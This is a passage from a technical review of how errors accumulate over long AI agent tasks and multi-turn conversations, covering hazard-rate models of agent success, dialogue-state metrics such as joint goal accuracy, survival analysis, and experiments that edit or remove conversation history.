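Independence fails in experiments, though this isn't always good news for the models. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on eight repetitive tasks, including arithmetic and reversing lists, with about 200,000 prompts. They report that the constant-error formula fitted poorly. Their own formula assumes that small internal errors build up together until they cross a threshold. It has two parameters, r for the noise and q for the number of ways to go wrong. When q = 2, the accuracy on a task of length c is

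accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r × c²))

If r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. With a constant error rate that also gave 63% at length 100, accuracy would be 80% at length 50 and 40% at length 200. Correlated errors can make a model look more reliable on short tasks but fail more abruptly on long ones.

The premise about recovery has the most direct evidence against it. A commenter on *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* replies to LeCun that "inner monologue works", meaning that models often do better when they write out their reasoning first. By LeCun's formula, the extra tokens should make a correct answer less likely. In the running-total task, Sinha and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 couldn't manage even four steps in a single reply without written reasoning, while the reasoning version, R1, managed over 100. GPT-5, released in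 2025, managed over 2,100 with at least an even chance of making no mistake. These results are hard to reconcile with a substantial, constant and irreversible risk of error at every token.

Bachmann and Nagarajan add that a program could check a model's output and go back whenever it found an error. They worry more about tasks in which the model never learns to predict the right token. In their example, several paths lead out from a starting point and only one reaches the goal. Each step after the first has only one possible continuation, so success depends on the first choice. Their trained models failed at that choice largely regardless of the path's length.

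A dialogue system can check and rewrite a draft, but it can't take back a message that a customer has read, and it may not be able to reverse a refund. But a conversation also brings in outside information between turns that can expose errors. A database result can contradict the system's assumption, and a customer who is told the wrong fee can object.

### Do AI agents have a half-life?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the constant-hazard model to whole tasks. He used data from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), in which the research organisation METR tested agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and measured each task's length by how long it took a person. Ord proposed that an agent has a fixed chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. An agent that succeeds at half of one-hour tasks would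 then succeed at a quarter of two-hour tasks, so its half-life is one hour. He suggested that this happens because long tasks consist of many subtasks, failing any subtask fails the whole task, and agents were bad at recovering from mistakes.

The model predicts that the length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, of the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model in the study, the 50% length was 59 minutes, which implies an 80% length of 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough, given the noise in the data. But across AI models, METR found that the 50% lengths were four to six times the 80% lengths, rather than the predicted three or so.

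Ord changed his mind in February 2026, after a reanalysis of METR's data added a second parameter, k, for how the hazard changes during a task. It used the Weibull curve,

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

where λ sets the timescale. The hazard is constant if k = 1, falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, reports that k was below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. The table shows the difference for an invented agent that succeeds at half of one-hour tasks.

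| | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Falling hazard (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Length at 80% success | 19 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Length at 99% success | 52 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Success on four-hour tasks | 6% | 20% |

Ord warns that the 99% lengths are very uncertain. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve and gives 99% lengths about twenty times as long.

A falling curve of this kind can appear even if agents don't become more reliable as they work. Suppose half of all tasks have a 2% chance of failure at every step and the other half have a 20% chance. The average hazard at the first step is 11%. By the eleventh step, most attempts at the hard tasks have already failed, so the average hazard among the surviving attempts is 4%, although the hazard of each task hasn't changed. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards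 of AI agents* that a Weibull curve with k below 1 could come from tasks whose hazards are all constant, or even from tasks whose hazards all rise.

Repeated attempts at the same task can help show whether the hazard changes during a task. If the hazard is constant within each task, the chance that two attempts at a 30-minute task both succeed should equal the chance that one attempt at a 60-minute task succeeds. If the hazard rises within tasks, the two shorter attempts should both succeed more often than the single longer one does. Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no evidence of falling hazards. For all five of the strongest models in METR's older data, including o3 and GPT-5, the results pointed to rising hazards. The newer data gave weaker support for a rise, and none of its ten strongest models showed one when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed with real people.

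These conclusions assume that the opening steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short one. Zhao tested this with chains of simple sums in which a 24-step task was the first half of a 48-step task. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. For gpt-oss-20b, extending the task from 48 steps to 96 lowered accuracy on the first 48 by about 32 percentage points. The longer tasks came with longer lists of numbers to read, which accounted for the largest part of the effect in both models. The comparison covers only the steps that the short and long tasks share, so a longer history of mistakes can't explain the extra failures.

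Zhao also gave Qwen3-8B the correct value at step 24 and asked for steps 25 to 48 as a new task. Failure rates fell to about the level of a 24-step task. The rates for the original long task already excluded runs with an earlier mistake, so correcting such mistakes does not explain the improvement. The shorter lists, or the absence of the model's own earlier reasoning, could explain it.

METR's data record only whether each attempt succeeded at the end. Zhao proves that whether longer tasks are harder from the start usually can't be determined from such data, and recommends also recording whether each attempt is still correct at fixed points during the task. In a conversation, this means scoring the turns.

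## Measuring accumulation in recorded conversations

An evaluator who has a mark for every turn in a set of transcripts can plot accuracy by turn number, compare the error rate after wrong turns with the rate after correct ones, or draw a survival curve of turns until the first failure. All three depend on what counts as a wrong turn. Some scoring rules count a single mistake again at every later turn, so errors seem to accumulate even if the system makes only one.

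### Accumulation created by the metric

The best-known of these rules is joint goal accuracy, which counts a turn as correct only if the system's whole record of what the user wants matches the reference. The record is divided into slots, such as a hotel's area and the number of guests. Suppose a user gives one new detail in each of ten turns, and the system misses only the detail from turn 3 and never adds it. The record is wrong from turn 3 onwards, so joint goal accuracy is 20%, although only one turn added an error.

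In recorded conversations, errors often carry over into later turns. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Mismatch between Multi-turn Dialogue and its Evaluation Metric in Dialogue State Tracking*, ran a system called SOM-DST on the 999 test conversations of MultiWOZ. The final record was wrong in 642 of them, and the first wrong turn usually came near the start. Dey, Kummara and Desarkar (2022), in *Towards Fair Evaluation of Dialogue State Tracking*, also tested SOM-DST on MultiWOZ. They found a wrong record at 3,456 of 7,368 turns but a new mistake at no more than 1,284, so at least 2,172 (about 63%) of the turns counted as wrong under joint goal accuracy had only inherited an error.

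Mistakes in the reference accumulate too. Dey and colleagues print a conversation in which the user accepts a suggested visit to All Saints Church. The system records the church but the reference doesn't, and this omission alone would make the system's record count as wrong for the rest of the conversation.

An older alternative, slot accuracy, scores each slot separately:

slot accuracy = (T − M − W) / T

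T is the number of slots the system could fill (30 in MultiWOZ), M is the number it missed or filled wrongly, and W is the number it filled when it should have left them empty. Most slots stay empty in a given conversation, so a system that records nothing scores about 81% on MultiWOZ. Kim and colleagues proposed relative slot accuracy, which replaces T with the number of slots that appear in either the system's record or the reference at that turn.

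Dey and colleagues proposed flexible goal accuracy. A turn with a new mistake still scores 0, but a turn whose only errors are old ones scores

1 − e^(−λx)

where x is the number of turns since the last new mistake and λ sets how quickly the score forgives. The table applies each measure to the ten-turn example.

| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Joint goal accuracy | 20% |
| Flexible goal accuracy (λ = 0.5) | 75% |
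| Relative slot accuracy | 86% |
| Share of turns with no new mistake | 90% |
| Slot accuracy | 97% |

Both repairs have problems. Relative slot accuracy still counts the missing detail at every later turn, although its weight shrinks from a third of the score at turn 3 to a tenth at turn 10. Its definition also gives a turn 0 when both records are empty, even though the system has done nothing wrong. Flexible goal accuracy depends on λ. When λ is 0, it equals joint goal accuracy, and when λ is very high, it equals the share of turns with no new mistake. *Granular Change Accuracy* (2024) objects that one new error still cancels the credit for everything else the system got right at that turn. When 11 people judged 100 conversations for Dey and colleagues, their ratings correlated at 0.37 with flexible goal accuracy and 0.33 with joint goal accuracy, a gap too small to show which metric matches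 human judgment better.

The choice of measure can change which system looks best. Of the ten systems that Kim and colleagues compared, TripPy came first on joint goal accuracy and eighth on relative slot accuracy. It got more records entirely right, but the records it got wrong contained more errors.

The 2022 survey *Do you follow me?* described joint goal accuracy as too harsh and slot accuracy as too lenient, but both were still the main measures in *Dynamic Knowledge Fusion for Multi-Domain Dialogue State Tracking* (2026). Joint goal accuracy is a reasonable measure of the consequences of errors, since a booking made from an incomplete record at turn 10 will be wrong no matter when the system missed the detail. But an evaluator who wants to know whether a system gets worse during a conversation needs the share of turns with a new mistake.

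### Accuracy by turn number

Accuracy can fall over a conversation because later requests are harder, even when the measure counts each mistake only once. In *ChartEditBench*, Kapadnis, Baghel and colleagues (2026) asked six models to edit the code for a chart five times in a row, each time starting from the model's own previous version. On a five-point scale, the average score fell from 2.46 on the first edit to 1.97 on the fifth for Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 1.62 to 1.09 for InternVL3-1B, a very small model. Kapadnis and colleagues attribute the decline to error accumulation.

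However, they had designed the edits to get harder, from changing colours and titles to converting one chart type into another. When they grouped the results by difficulty instead of turn, Haiku's score fell from 2.45 on easy edits to 2.00 on hard ones, and InternVL3-1B's fell from 1.62 to 1.11. Difficulty alone could explain nearly all of the decline. The metric may also have contributed. Visual similarity fell most steeply, and it compares the whole chart with the target, so it counts an old mistake again after every edit. Scores for following the current instruction stayed roughly level.

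*ThReadMed-QA* (Munnangi and Savage, 2026) uses medical questions that real patients asked on a Reddit forum where verified physicians reply. Five models answered 948 questions from 238 test conversations, in order, with their own earlier answers in the history. GPT-4o compared each answer with the physician's and marked it correct (100), partly correct (50) or wrong (0). A second test replaced the model's earlier answers with the physicians' replies to find out how much the difficulty of the questions mattered. Its results are in the last column of the table.

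| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turns 4–6 | Turn 3, physicians' replies as history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.2 | 64.3 | 59.0 | 61.4 | 50.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.3 | 51.9 | 47.3 | 46.4 | 50.8 |
| GPT-4o | 58.2 | 51.8 | 50.2 | 52.6 | 45.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.3 | 44.7 | 42.6 | 43.6 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.1 | 40.5 | 40.1 | 41.0 | 35.7 |

All five models scored 7 to 25 points lower at turn 3 than at turn 1 when given their own answers as history, and the share of wrong answers roughly tripled. Every conversation had at least three turns, so this decline doesn't come from comparing different conversations. Changes after turn 3 might come from that, because only 109 conversations reached a fourth turn and only 40 reached a sixth. GPT-5's score may have risen slightly after turn 3 just because patients in longer conversations asked easier questions.

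Munnangi and Savage conclude that scores declined mainly because follow-up questions are harder. If the models' own mistakes had caused the decline, scores should have recovered when physicians wrote the conversation history. With that history, scores were lower for GPT-5, GPT-4o and Llama, modestly higher for Claude Haiku and not significantly different for Gemini.

This is good evidence against the models' own errors being the main cause, but restoring the physician's reply in the second test also removed a mismatch between the conversation and the patients' follow-ups, which were written to the physician. If a physician tells a patient to stop taking ibuprofen and the patient asks "For how long?", the question makes little sense if the model never mentioned ibuprofen. Removing this mismatch should help, as should removing the model's errors.

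Since three models got worse, either something about the physicians' replies or the loss of the models' own replies must have hurt them. Munnangi and Savage suggest that a model's earlier answers help it with later ones. The length of the replies may also have mattered. Physicians' replies averaged 62 words and the models' 227 to 386, so a model that copied the physicians' brevity might have left out a warning that the judge required. Munnangi and Savage attribute 156% of GPT-5's decline to difficulty, and because that share is above 100%, the two tests must differ in some other way too.

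A model can also score lower on follow-ups even when they are no harder as medical questions. A patient may write little more than "That makes sense", and the physician may add a safety warning in reply. The judge then scores the model partly on whether it gives the same warning unprompted. Munnangi and Savage recommend checking the judge's scores against physicians' ratings in future work.

### Eight turns of changes to one program

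In a coding conversation, an evaluator can run the same tests after every turn. Ma, Huang and colleagues did this with 542 short Python tasks in *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (July 2026). At turn 1, the model wrote a function. Over the next seven turns, the researchers asked it to reject invalid input, accept numbers written as text, store earlier results, add a feature, turn the function into a class, add logging or usage statistics, and speed up the algorithm. After each turn, they ran the original task's tests, changing only how the tests called the code once it had become a class. The table shows the average percentage of tests passed.

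| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 6 | Turn 7 | Turn 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.2 | 79.9 | 75.9 | 74.9 | 74.8 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 87.6 | 81.3 | 80.4 | 78.5 | 78.3 | 75.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 84.5 | 75.4 | 63.5 | 61.8 | 58.8 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 72.7 | 62.8 | 49.5 | 66.5 | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 77.5 | 71.3 | 24.7 | 56.8 | 49.9 | 51.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.1 | 63.0 | 49.5 | 47.4 | 47.7 | 31.6 |

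Depending on the model, between 40% and 73% of tasks passed fewer tests at turn 8 than at turn 1. The decline was uneven. GPT-4o lost 14 of its 18 points in turns 2 and 3, when the new code had to decide which inputs to accept, and then almost nothing until turn 8. Each run of the tests covers the whole program, so a feature that breaks at turn 2 lowers the score at every turn until the model repairs it. GPT-4o's flat stretch therefore indicates little net new damage. Some models also repaired a good deal. DeepSeek-R1-Distill recovered 32 points between turns 3 and 6, though it still finished well below where it started.

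Most of this accumulation needn't involve propagation. In 46% to 82% of the tasks where a model's first version passed every test, the code failed at least one test by turn 8. An earlier detected error can't explain the first failure in those conversations. Four annotators examined 384 failures and attributed 56% to conflicts between new code and earlier requirements, such as a validation check that rejects input the task allows. They attributed 21% to the model forgetting some or all of what it had to preserve.

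Ma and colleagues also tried a safeguard. Whenever a change lowered the pass rate, the model received the last version that had passed, the number of failed tests and one more attempt. DeepSeek-V3's final pass rate rose from 75.8% to 87.9% and Llama's from 31.6% to 47.3%. Reminding the models of earlier requirements raised the rates less, to 80.1% and 35.8%. The gain from the safeguard doesn't measure the damage from a faulty history, because the model also got a second try and feedback from the same tests used to score it.

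All the models in the coding and medical studies date from 2025 or earlier, so models from late 2026 may do much better on the same tasks.

### Errors that follow errors

Conditional error rates can show whether the same conversations keep going wrong, which a curve by turn number can't show because it averages over conversations. Munnangi and Savage compared how often a model's answer was wrong after a wrong answer and after a correct one.

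| Model | Wrong after a wrong answer | Wrong after a correct answer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.6% | 6.3% | 6.1 |
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 8.3% | 4.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.1% | 13.3% | 3.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.7% | 15.6% | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.9% | 22.0% | 1.9 |

They call the first of these rates the error propagation rate and describe the errors as cascading. GPT-5 has the highest ratio mainly because it rarely makes an error after a correct answer. Its error rate after a wrong answer is the second lowest of the five models, though this estimate is uncertain (95% confidence interval 27% to 50%). The comparison also leaves out answers that followed partly correct ones, and partly correct answers made up 48% to 72% of each model's total.

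The larger problem is that one error can follow another without being caused by it. Suppose half of all conversations are easy, with a 2% chance of error on every turn, and half are hard, with a 30% chance. No turn affects any other. The table shows what to expect from 1,000 pairs of neighbouring turns from each kind of conversation.

| | Easy | Hard | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First turn wrong | 20 | 300 | 320 |
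| First turn wrong, second also wrong | 0.4 | 90 | 90.4 |
| First turn correct | 980 | 700 | 1,680 |
| First turn correct, second wrong | 19.6 | 210 | 229.6 |

The error rate is 28% (90.4 / 320) after a wrong turn and 14% (229.6 / 1,680) after a correct one. Errors are about 2.1 times as likely after a wrong turn because a conversation with a wrong turn is more likely to be one of the hard ones.

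A different mixture gives GPT-5's figures. If one conversation in ten has a 60% error rate and the rest have 4%, the model is wrong 39% of the time after an error and 6.5% of the time after a correct turn, a ratio of 6.0. The two-state chain from the previous section, in which one error makes the next more likely, could produce the same pair of rates, so an evaluator can't tell from the rates alone which explanation is right.

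Position in the conversation causes a similar problem. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) found that, in a model's written reasoning, 8.9% of steps were wrong after a wrong step and 3.1% after a correct one. Errors also became more common as the reasoning went on. The paper acknowledges that steps with a correct history tend to come early, so part of the gap may be due to their position rather than to earlier errors.

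An evaluator can partly account for differences in difficulty between conversations by looking at the order of errors within each one. Two errors in a four-turn conversation can fall in six arrangements, and in three of those they are adjacent. If the errors are adjacent in far more than half of such conversations, differences in difficulty between conversations can't fully explain the pattern. It may still arise because users asked two hard questions in a row.

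The test with physicians' replies could have provided a stronger check, because a model's wrong answer at one turn never appears in its history at the next. If errors still followed errors, the cause would have to be something other than the earlier wrong answer. Munnangi and Savage report only average scores for this test.

Conditional rates can also miss real propagation, as when an agent repeats a misquoted fee after two correct turns.

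### Survival to the first failure

A survival curve follows each conversation only until its first failure, so a mistake can't count twice. But some conversations end before anything has gone wrong, and the evaluator has to decide what to do with them. The usual answer is the Kaplan–Meier estimate:

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − d_t/n_t)

Here n₁ is the number of conversations that reach turn 1 without a failure, d₁ is the number of those that fail there, and so on for later turns. A conversation that ends without a failure, which statisticians call right-censored, counts in n through its last turn and then drops out. An invented set of 100 conversations, with a maximum of three turns, shows how this works.

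| Turn | Reach it without a failure | Fail at it | End after it without a failure | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 30 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 60 | 6 | 24 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 30 | 3 | 27 | 0.73 |

Counting the 54 conversations that ended early as successes would give a three-turn survival of 81%. Discarding them would give 27 out of 46, or 59%. The Kaplan–Meier estimate is 73%, which matches the 10% risk at every turn.

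The estimate assumes that if the conversations that ended early had continued, they would have had the same risk as those that did. This is doubtful in customer service. Customers with simple questions leave satisfied after two turns, so the later part of the curve describes harder conversations and is too low for a typical customer. Other customers hang up because they can see the conversation going wrong, which hides failures that were about to happen and makes the curve too high.

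Researchers can avoid the problem by letting every conversation run until it fails or reaches a fixed limit. The Kaplan–Meier estimate then equals the share of conversations that haven't yet failed. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) uses a limit of ten turns and defines failure as the first turn with a safety score below a threshold. In *Time-to-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) started with questions that nine models had answered correctly, then used up to eight follow-up messages to press the models to change their answers. They counted the first wrong answer as failure.

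*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) shows how much the timing of failures can vary between models. Agents played a 20-step game based on the marshmallow test, in which they could take a small reward at once or wait until the end for a larger one. Taking the small reward counted as failure. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a low, nearly constant risk of failure at each step. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite failed mostly at the start, while Llama-3.1-8B's failures peaked both early and late.

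To find out what affects the risk, Bogdanov and colleagues used a regression for the hazard at step t, h_t:

log(h_t / (1 − h_t)) = α_t + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Each step has its own baseline, α_t, and each x describes a condition of the run. For example, telling the agent to act as a child multiplied the odds of failure at a given step by 8.65 compared with telling it to act as an adult. The same method could adjust a survival curve for the difficulty of each request, but only if someone had recorded that difficulty.

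Such models can mislead when a variable grows with the length of the conversation. Li and colleagues report that an abrupt change of meaning between consecutive user messages raises the risk of failure, while the total change so far is "protective". The total tends to be larger in longer conversations, which could make it look protective in some of their models even if it had no effect. They also report that conversations with the most total change typically failed after only 4.2 turns, which fits less well with a protective effect.

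Because these curves don't show any recovery after the first failure, some researchers use a looser definition of survival. Ma and colleagues count a task as surviving whenever its code passes at least half of the tests, so a task can fail and later count as surviving again.

*One Battle After Another* (Jia, Shen and colleagues, 2025) ends a conversation when the model fails three turns in a row. A simulated user adds, changes and drops requirements, such as words to avoid, and switches between topics. A turn fails if the reply breaks any current requirement. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had reached three straight failures in half of their 150 conversations by about turn 15, and most of the other eight models by about turn 10. These results can't be compared with results from tests that stop at the first failure. When Jia and colleagues applied that stricter rule, GPT-5 averaged between six and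 seven fully correct turns and Llama 4 Maverick between one and two.

Under the three-failure rule, GPT-5 failed 27% of its turns, and its conversations averaged 19 turns. If its failures had been independent, conversations would have averaged about 68 turns before three failures in a row, or about 36 turns if they had been capped at 50, so the failures clearly clustered. Jia and colleagues also report that GPT-5 recovered after only 29% of failed turns, but the stopping rule lowers this figure because each conversation it ends must finish with two failed recoveries. The clustering could come from propagation, but requirements also accumulate during a conversation, and one that the model can't meet may still apply at the next turn.

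## Experiments that change the conversation history

A recorded conversation shows what happened after an error, but not what would have happened without it. To find out, a researcher has to run the same turn with different histories. Suppose a researcher runs turn 5 of the invented airline conversation 100 times with the agent's false $75 quote from turn 2 in the history, and 100 times with that quote corrected to $50. Suppose also that the agent misquotes the fee in 40 runs with the false quote and in three with the correct one. The customer's question is the same every time, so the earlier error accounts for the difference of 37 percentage points.

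The estimate depends on what the researcher changes. Deleting the message from turn 2 instead of correcting it would remove the wrong fee, but it would also shorten the history and leave the agent with no fee to repeat.

| What the researcher does | What stays the same | What the difference estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Splits one instruction over several turns | The task and its information | The total cost of receiving the information in pieces |
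| Plants wrong answers in earlier turns | The number of turns and the current question | The effect of past errors in the history |
| Removes the system's replies | The user's messages | The net effect of the replies, including their length and anything useful in them |
| Swaps the replies for unrelated text of equal length | The user's messages and the length | The effect of what the replies contain |
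| Swaps the whole history for a correct summary | The current message | The benefit of the summary as a remedy |
| Edits the history but not the backend, or the reverse | Whichever one the researcher leaves alone | The effect of a history that misdescribes the backend |

### Splitting one task over several turns

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) splits instructions into pieces and reveals at most one per turn. In one example, a user asks how long Jay needs to get ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that the fight is with his sister, that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes. A model that responds after the fourth message will probably answer "three hours". With the fifth message, the right answer becomes five hours, because eight snowballs melt every hour, but "three hours" is already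 in the conversation history.

Each model received every instruction in three forms. The full form was the original instruction in one message. The concatenated form listed reworded pieces of the instruction in one message, to check that the rewording hadn't lost information. In the split form, GPT-4o-mini played a user who revealed the pieces over several turns.

The fifteen models were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout, OLMo 2 13B, Phi-4, DeepSeek-R1 and Command A. They wrote Python functions, database queries and calls to software tools, solved school maths problems, captioned tables and summarised documents. With about 600 instructions and ten runs of each form, the experiment produced over 200,000 conversations.

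Nearly every score was lower in the split form. Concatenated scores averaged 95% of full ones, so the rewording explains little of the loss.

Laban and colleagues summarise the result as a fall from about 90% to about 65%, but the scores they print for each model and task average about 66% for full instructions and 40% for split ones. They calculate their headline figure, an average drop of 39%, by dividing the split score by the full score for each model and task and then averaging the results. GPT-4.1's score for Python functions fell from 96.6 to 72.6, a drop of 25%, and its score for database queries fell from 93.0 to 46.0, a drop of 51%. Low scores can strongly influence this average. Claude 3 Haiku's score for document summaries fell by only ten points, from 11.6 to 1.6, but that counts as a drop of 86%.

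Laban and colleagues also divide the loss into a drop in aptitude and a rise in unreliability. Aptitude is the 90th-percentile score over the ten runs of an instruction, which is close to the model's best. Unreliability is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Splitting the instructions lowered aptitude by 16% on average and raised unreliability by 112%. They conclude that the loss comes mostly from the rise in unreliability.

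The division between aptitude and unreliability is hard to interpret for the four tasks marked right or wrong. A model that solves an instruction in all ten runs has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 0. If it solves the split version in six of the ten, its aptitude is still 100, but its unreliability rises to 100. With the usual percentile calculation, aptitude doesn't fall until fewer than two runs succeed. The figures therefore show that models could still solve most split instructions some of the time, but not why the other runs failed.

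The published version, *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026), gives the same headline figures, except that the loss of aptitude is 15%. It also explains that a split conversation gets the score of its best answer, so a model with five turns can have five attempts. The single-message forms allow one. The comparison therefore favours the split form, and the real cost may be larger. (The paper won a Best Paper Award at the machine-learning conference ICLR, according to Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation* (2026), the page for its code.)

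A smaller test suggests that the loss doesn't grow much with the number of turns. Laban and colleagues split 31 instructions into two to eight pieces and gave them to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Both models became much less reliable with two pieces, and splitting the instructions further made little difference. If every turn added a risk of error, the models should have been much less reliable with eight pieces than with two. The result fits better with a model committing to an answer too early and then sticking to it. Translation scores, by contrast, didn't fall when the user supplied a document two sentences at a time, since a model can translate most sentences without revising earlier ones.

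Another test comes closer to isolating the effect of the conversation history. At the end of a split conversation, the user repeated all the pieces in one message. GPT-4o scored 76.6 across four tasks, compared with 90.9 when it received them in a single message with no earlier conversation. GPT-4o-mini scored 66.5, compared with 84.4. The last message contained the same information in both cases, so the gaps of 14 and 18 points must come from the earlier conversation. Wrong answers in that conversation, its length, or both could explain the gaps.

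Training can recover much of the lost performance. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained five models, including Llama 3.1 8B, to match their own single-message answers and to hold off answering while information was missing. It concludes that this kind of failure is largely fixable, which suggests that the failure comes more from learned behavior than from a limit on what the models can do.

### Planting wrong answers

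Splitting a task across turns changes the length of the history, the order of the information and the model's replies all at once. In their running-total task, Sinha and colleagues separated the effect of length from that of past errors by writing artificial histories in which a chosen share of the model's answers was wrong, then measuring accuracy at turn 100.

Comparing turn 1 with turn 100 on an error-free history shows the effect of length. To show the effect of past errors, the comparison holds length fixed at turn 100 and sets error-free histories against ones with planted errors. The smaller Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models lost accuracy by turn 100 even when every earlier answer was right. Length had little effect on three very large models from 2024 and 2025, Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which were almost perfect at turn 100 on an error-free history. But their accuracy fell as the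 share of planted errors rose.

Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning. They score only each turn's own update, so a wrong total carried forward would not by itself explain the effect. This is strong evidence that errors propagate, although planted errors may differ from the ones a model would make itself.

Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before answering had about the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues found that the written reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers. They suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the models to solve the task instead of continuing the pattern in the conversation, or that deleting the reasoning from earlier turns helps. For models without this kind of training, keeping only the most recent turns in the history also helped. Telling models to recheck their previous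 total was less reliable. It helped Gemma 3 models at first, but the extra text used up their context sooner.

Written reasoning doesn't give the same protection in other tasks. *Contextual Drag* (2026) put failed attempts at a problem into the prompts of reasoning models and found that the models became more likely to fail too. The effect was largest for small open models but still present for the strongest ones. In the Game of 24, where a player combines four numbers to make 24, new solutions remained close in structure to the failed one. Labelling the attempt as wrong generally didn't stop this.

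The difference in design can explain the conflict. In the running-total task, the history contains only bare numbers and each turn is a simple addition, so there is no flawed argument to copy, as there is in a failed attempt at the same puzzle. The experiment with split instructions also lets a model build on its own premature answer. In that experiment, the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 had average drops of 36% and 39%, about the same as the other models.

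*Pigeonholing* (2026) tested whether wrong answers planted in earlier turns do less harm on problems a model normally gets right. It compared accuracy on each spatial-reasoning problem with and without the planted answers. If confidence protected a model, the problems it usually solved should have remained the ones it solved most often. The correlation between the two accuracies was 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 0.13 for GPT-4.1, which is too low to distinguish from zero. These correlations don't measure how far accuracy fell.

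### Removing the system's replies

If a system's own earlier replies mislead it, deleting them from the history should improve its later ones. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on real conversations between people and chatbots, using GPT-5.2 and three smaller reasoning models: Qwen3-4B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. Each model answered the same user message with the full history and with four reduced versions of it, and GPT-5 judged which reply was better.

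- With one-sentence summaries in place of the chatbot's earlier replies, the new replies were often better than with the full history.
- With only the previous exchange, they were often about as good.
- With only the user's messages, they were slightly worse.
- With no history at all, they were much worse.

So little history was enough partly because 36.4% of the later user messages made sense without any of it. The main test used a reference history, meaning that the earlier replies came from the recorded chats. When Huang and colleagues used each model's own earlier replies instead, keeping only the user's messages often worked about as well as keeping the full history.

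They also looked for "context pollution", in which mistakes or habits from earlier replies reappear in later ones. In one conversation, a user asked for code that used UMAP and later asked for a different method, t-SNE. The model carried over a setting from the UMAP code, which introduced a bug. Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as a judge, found context pollution in 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2 (14.3%), in 59 of 150 conversations.

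Huang and colleagues then took the 96 cases in the three most common categories, replaced all the earlier replies with unrelated text or code of the same length, and generated the final reply again. The judge found no pollution in any of the new replies, although in one of them GPT-5.2 apologised for the "unrelated garbage text" as if it had written it. This is good evidence that length alone didn't cause the problem, but the perfect result is less impressive than it looks because unrelated text contains no relevant mistake to carry over. Some of the 96 cases might also have disappeared if the model had tried again with the original replies, and running that comparison would show how many.

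Removing the model's replies from the history recovered part of the accuracy lost on the split maths problems from Laban and colleagues. Şenol tested this more formally in November 2026, using 48 of those problems and fixing the analysis in advance. Each model answered with and without its own earlier replies in the history, while the user's messages stayed the same.

| Model | Solved with its replies | Solved without them | Solved only without them | Solved only with them |
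|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 33 | 43 | 12 | 2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 41 | 46 | 6 | 1 |
| Mistral-7B | 3 | 17 | 16 | 2 |

The difference for Llama 4 Scout is small enough to be chance. In many of Mistral-7B's failures, the model kept replying that it needed more information, even after the user had supplied everything. Those replies had been reasonable earlier in the conversation, so a history can do harm without containing a mistake. An experiment that removes all the model's replies therefore measures more than error propagation.

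### When later turns need the replies

Removing replies also deletes useful content. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations*, from November 2026, compared full histories with ones that left out everything the assistant had written or done. It used three benchmarks that depend on earlier replies to different degrees. In the split tasks, the user's messages contain everything the model needs. In CollabLLM, a simulated user and the model work through maths and programming problems together. In τ²-bench, the agent's earlier turns contain the results of its database and diagnostic calls.

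| Model | Split tasks, full history → replies removed | CollabLLM | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4 | 60.4% → 74.5% | 55.0% → 60.0% | 68.4% → 0% |
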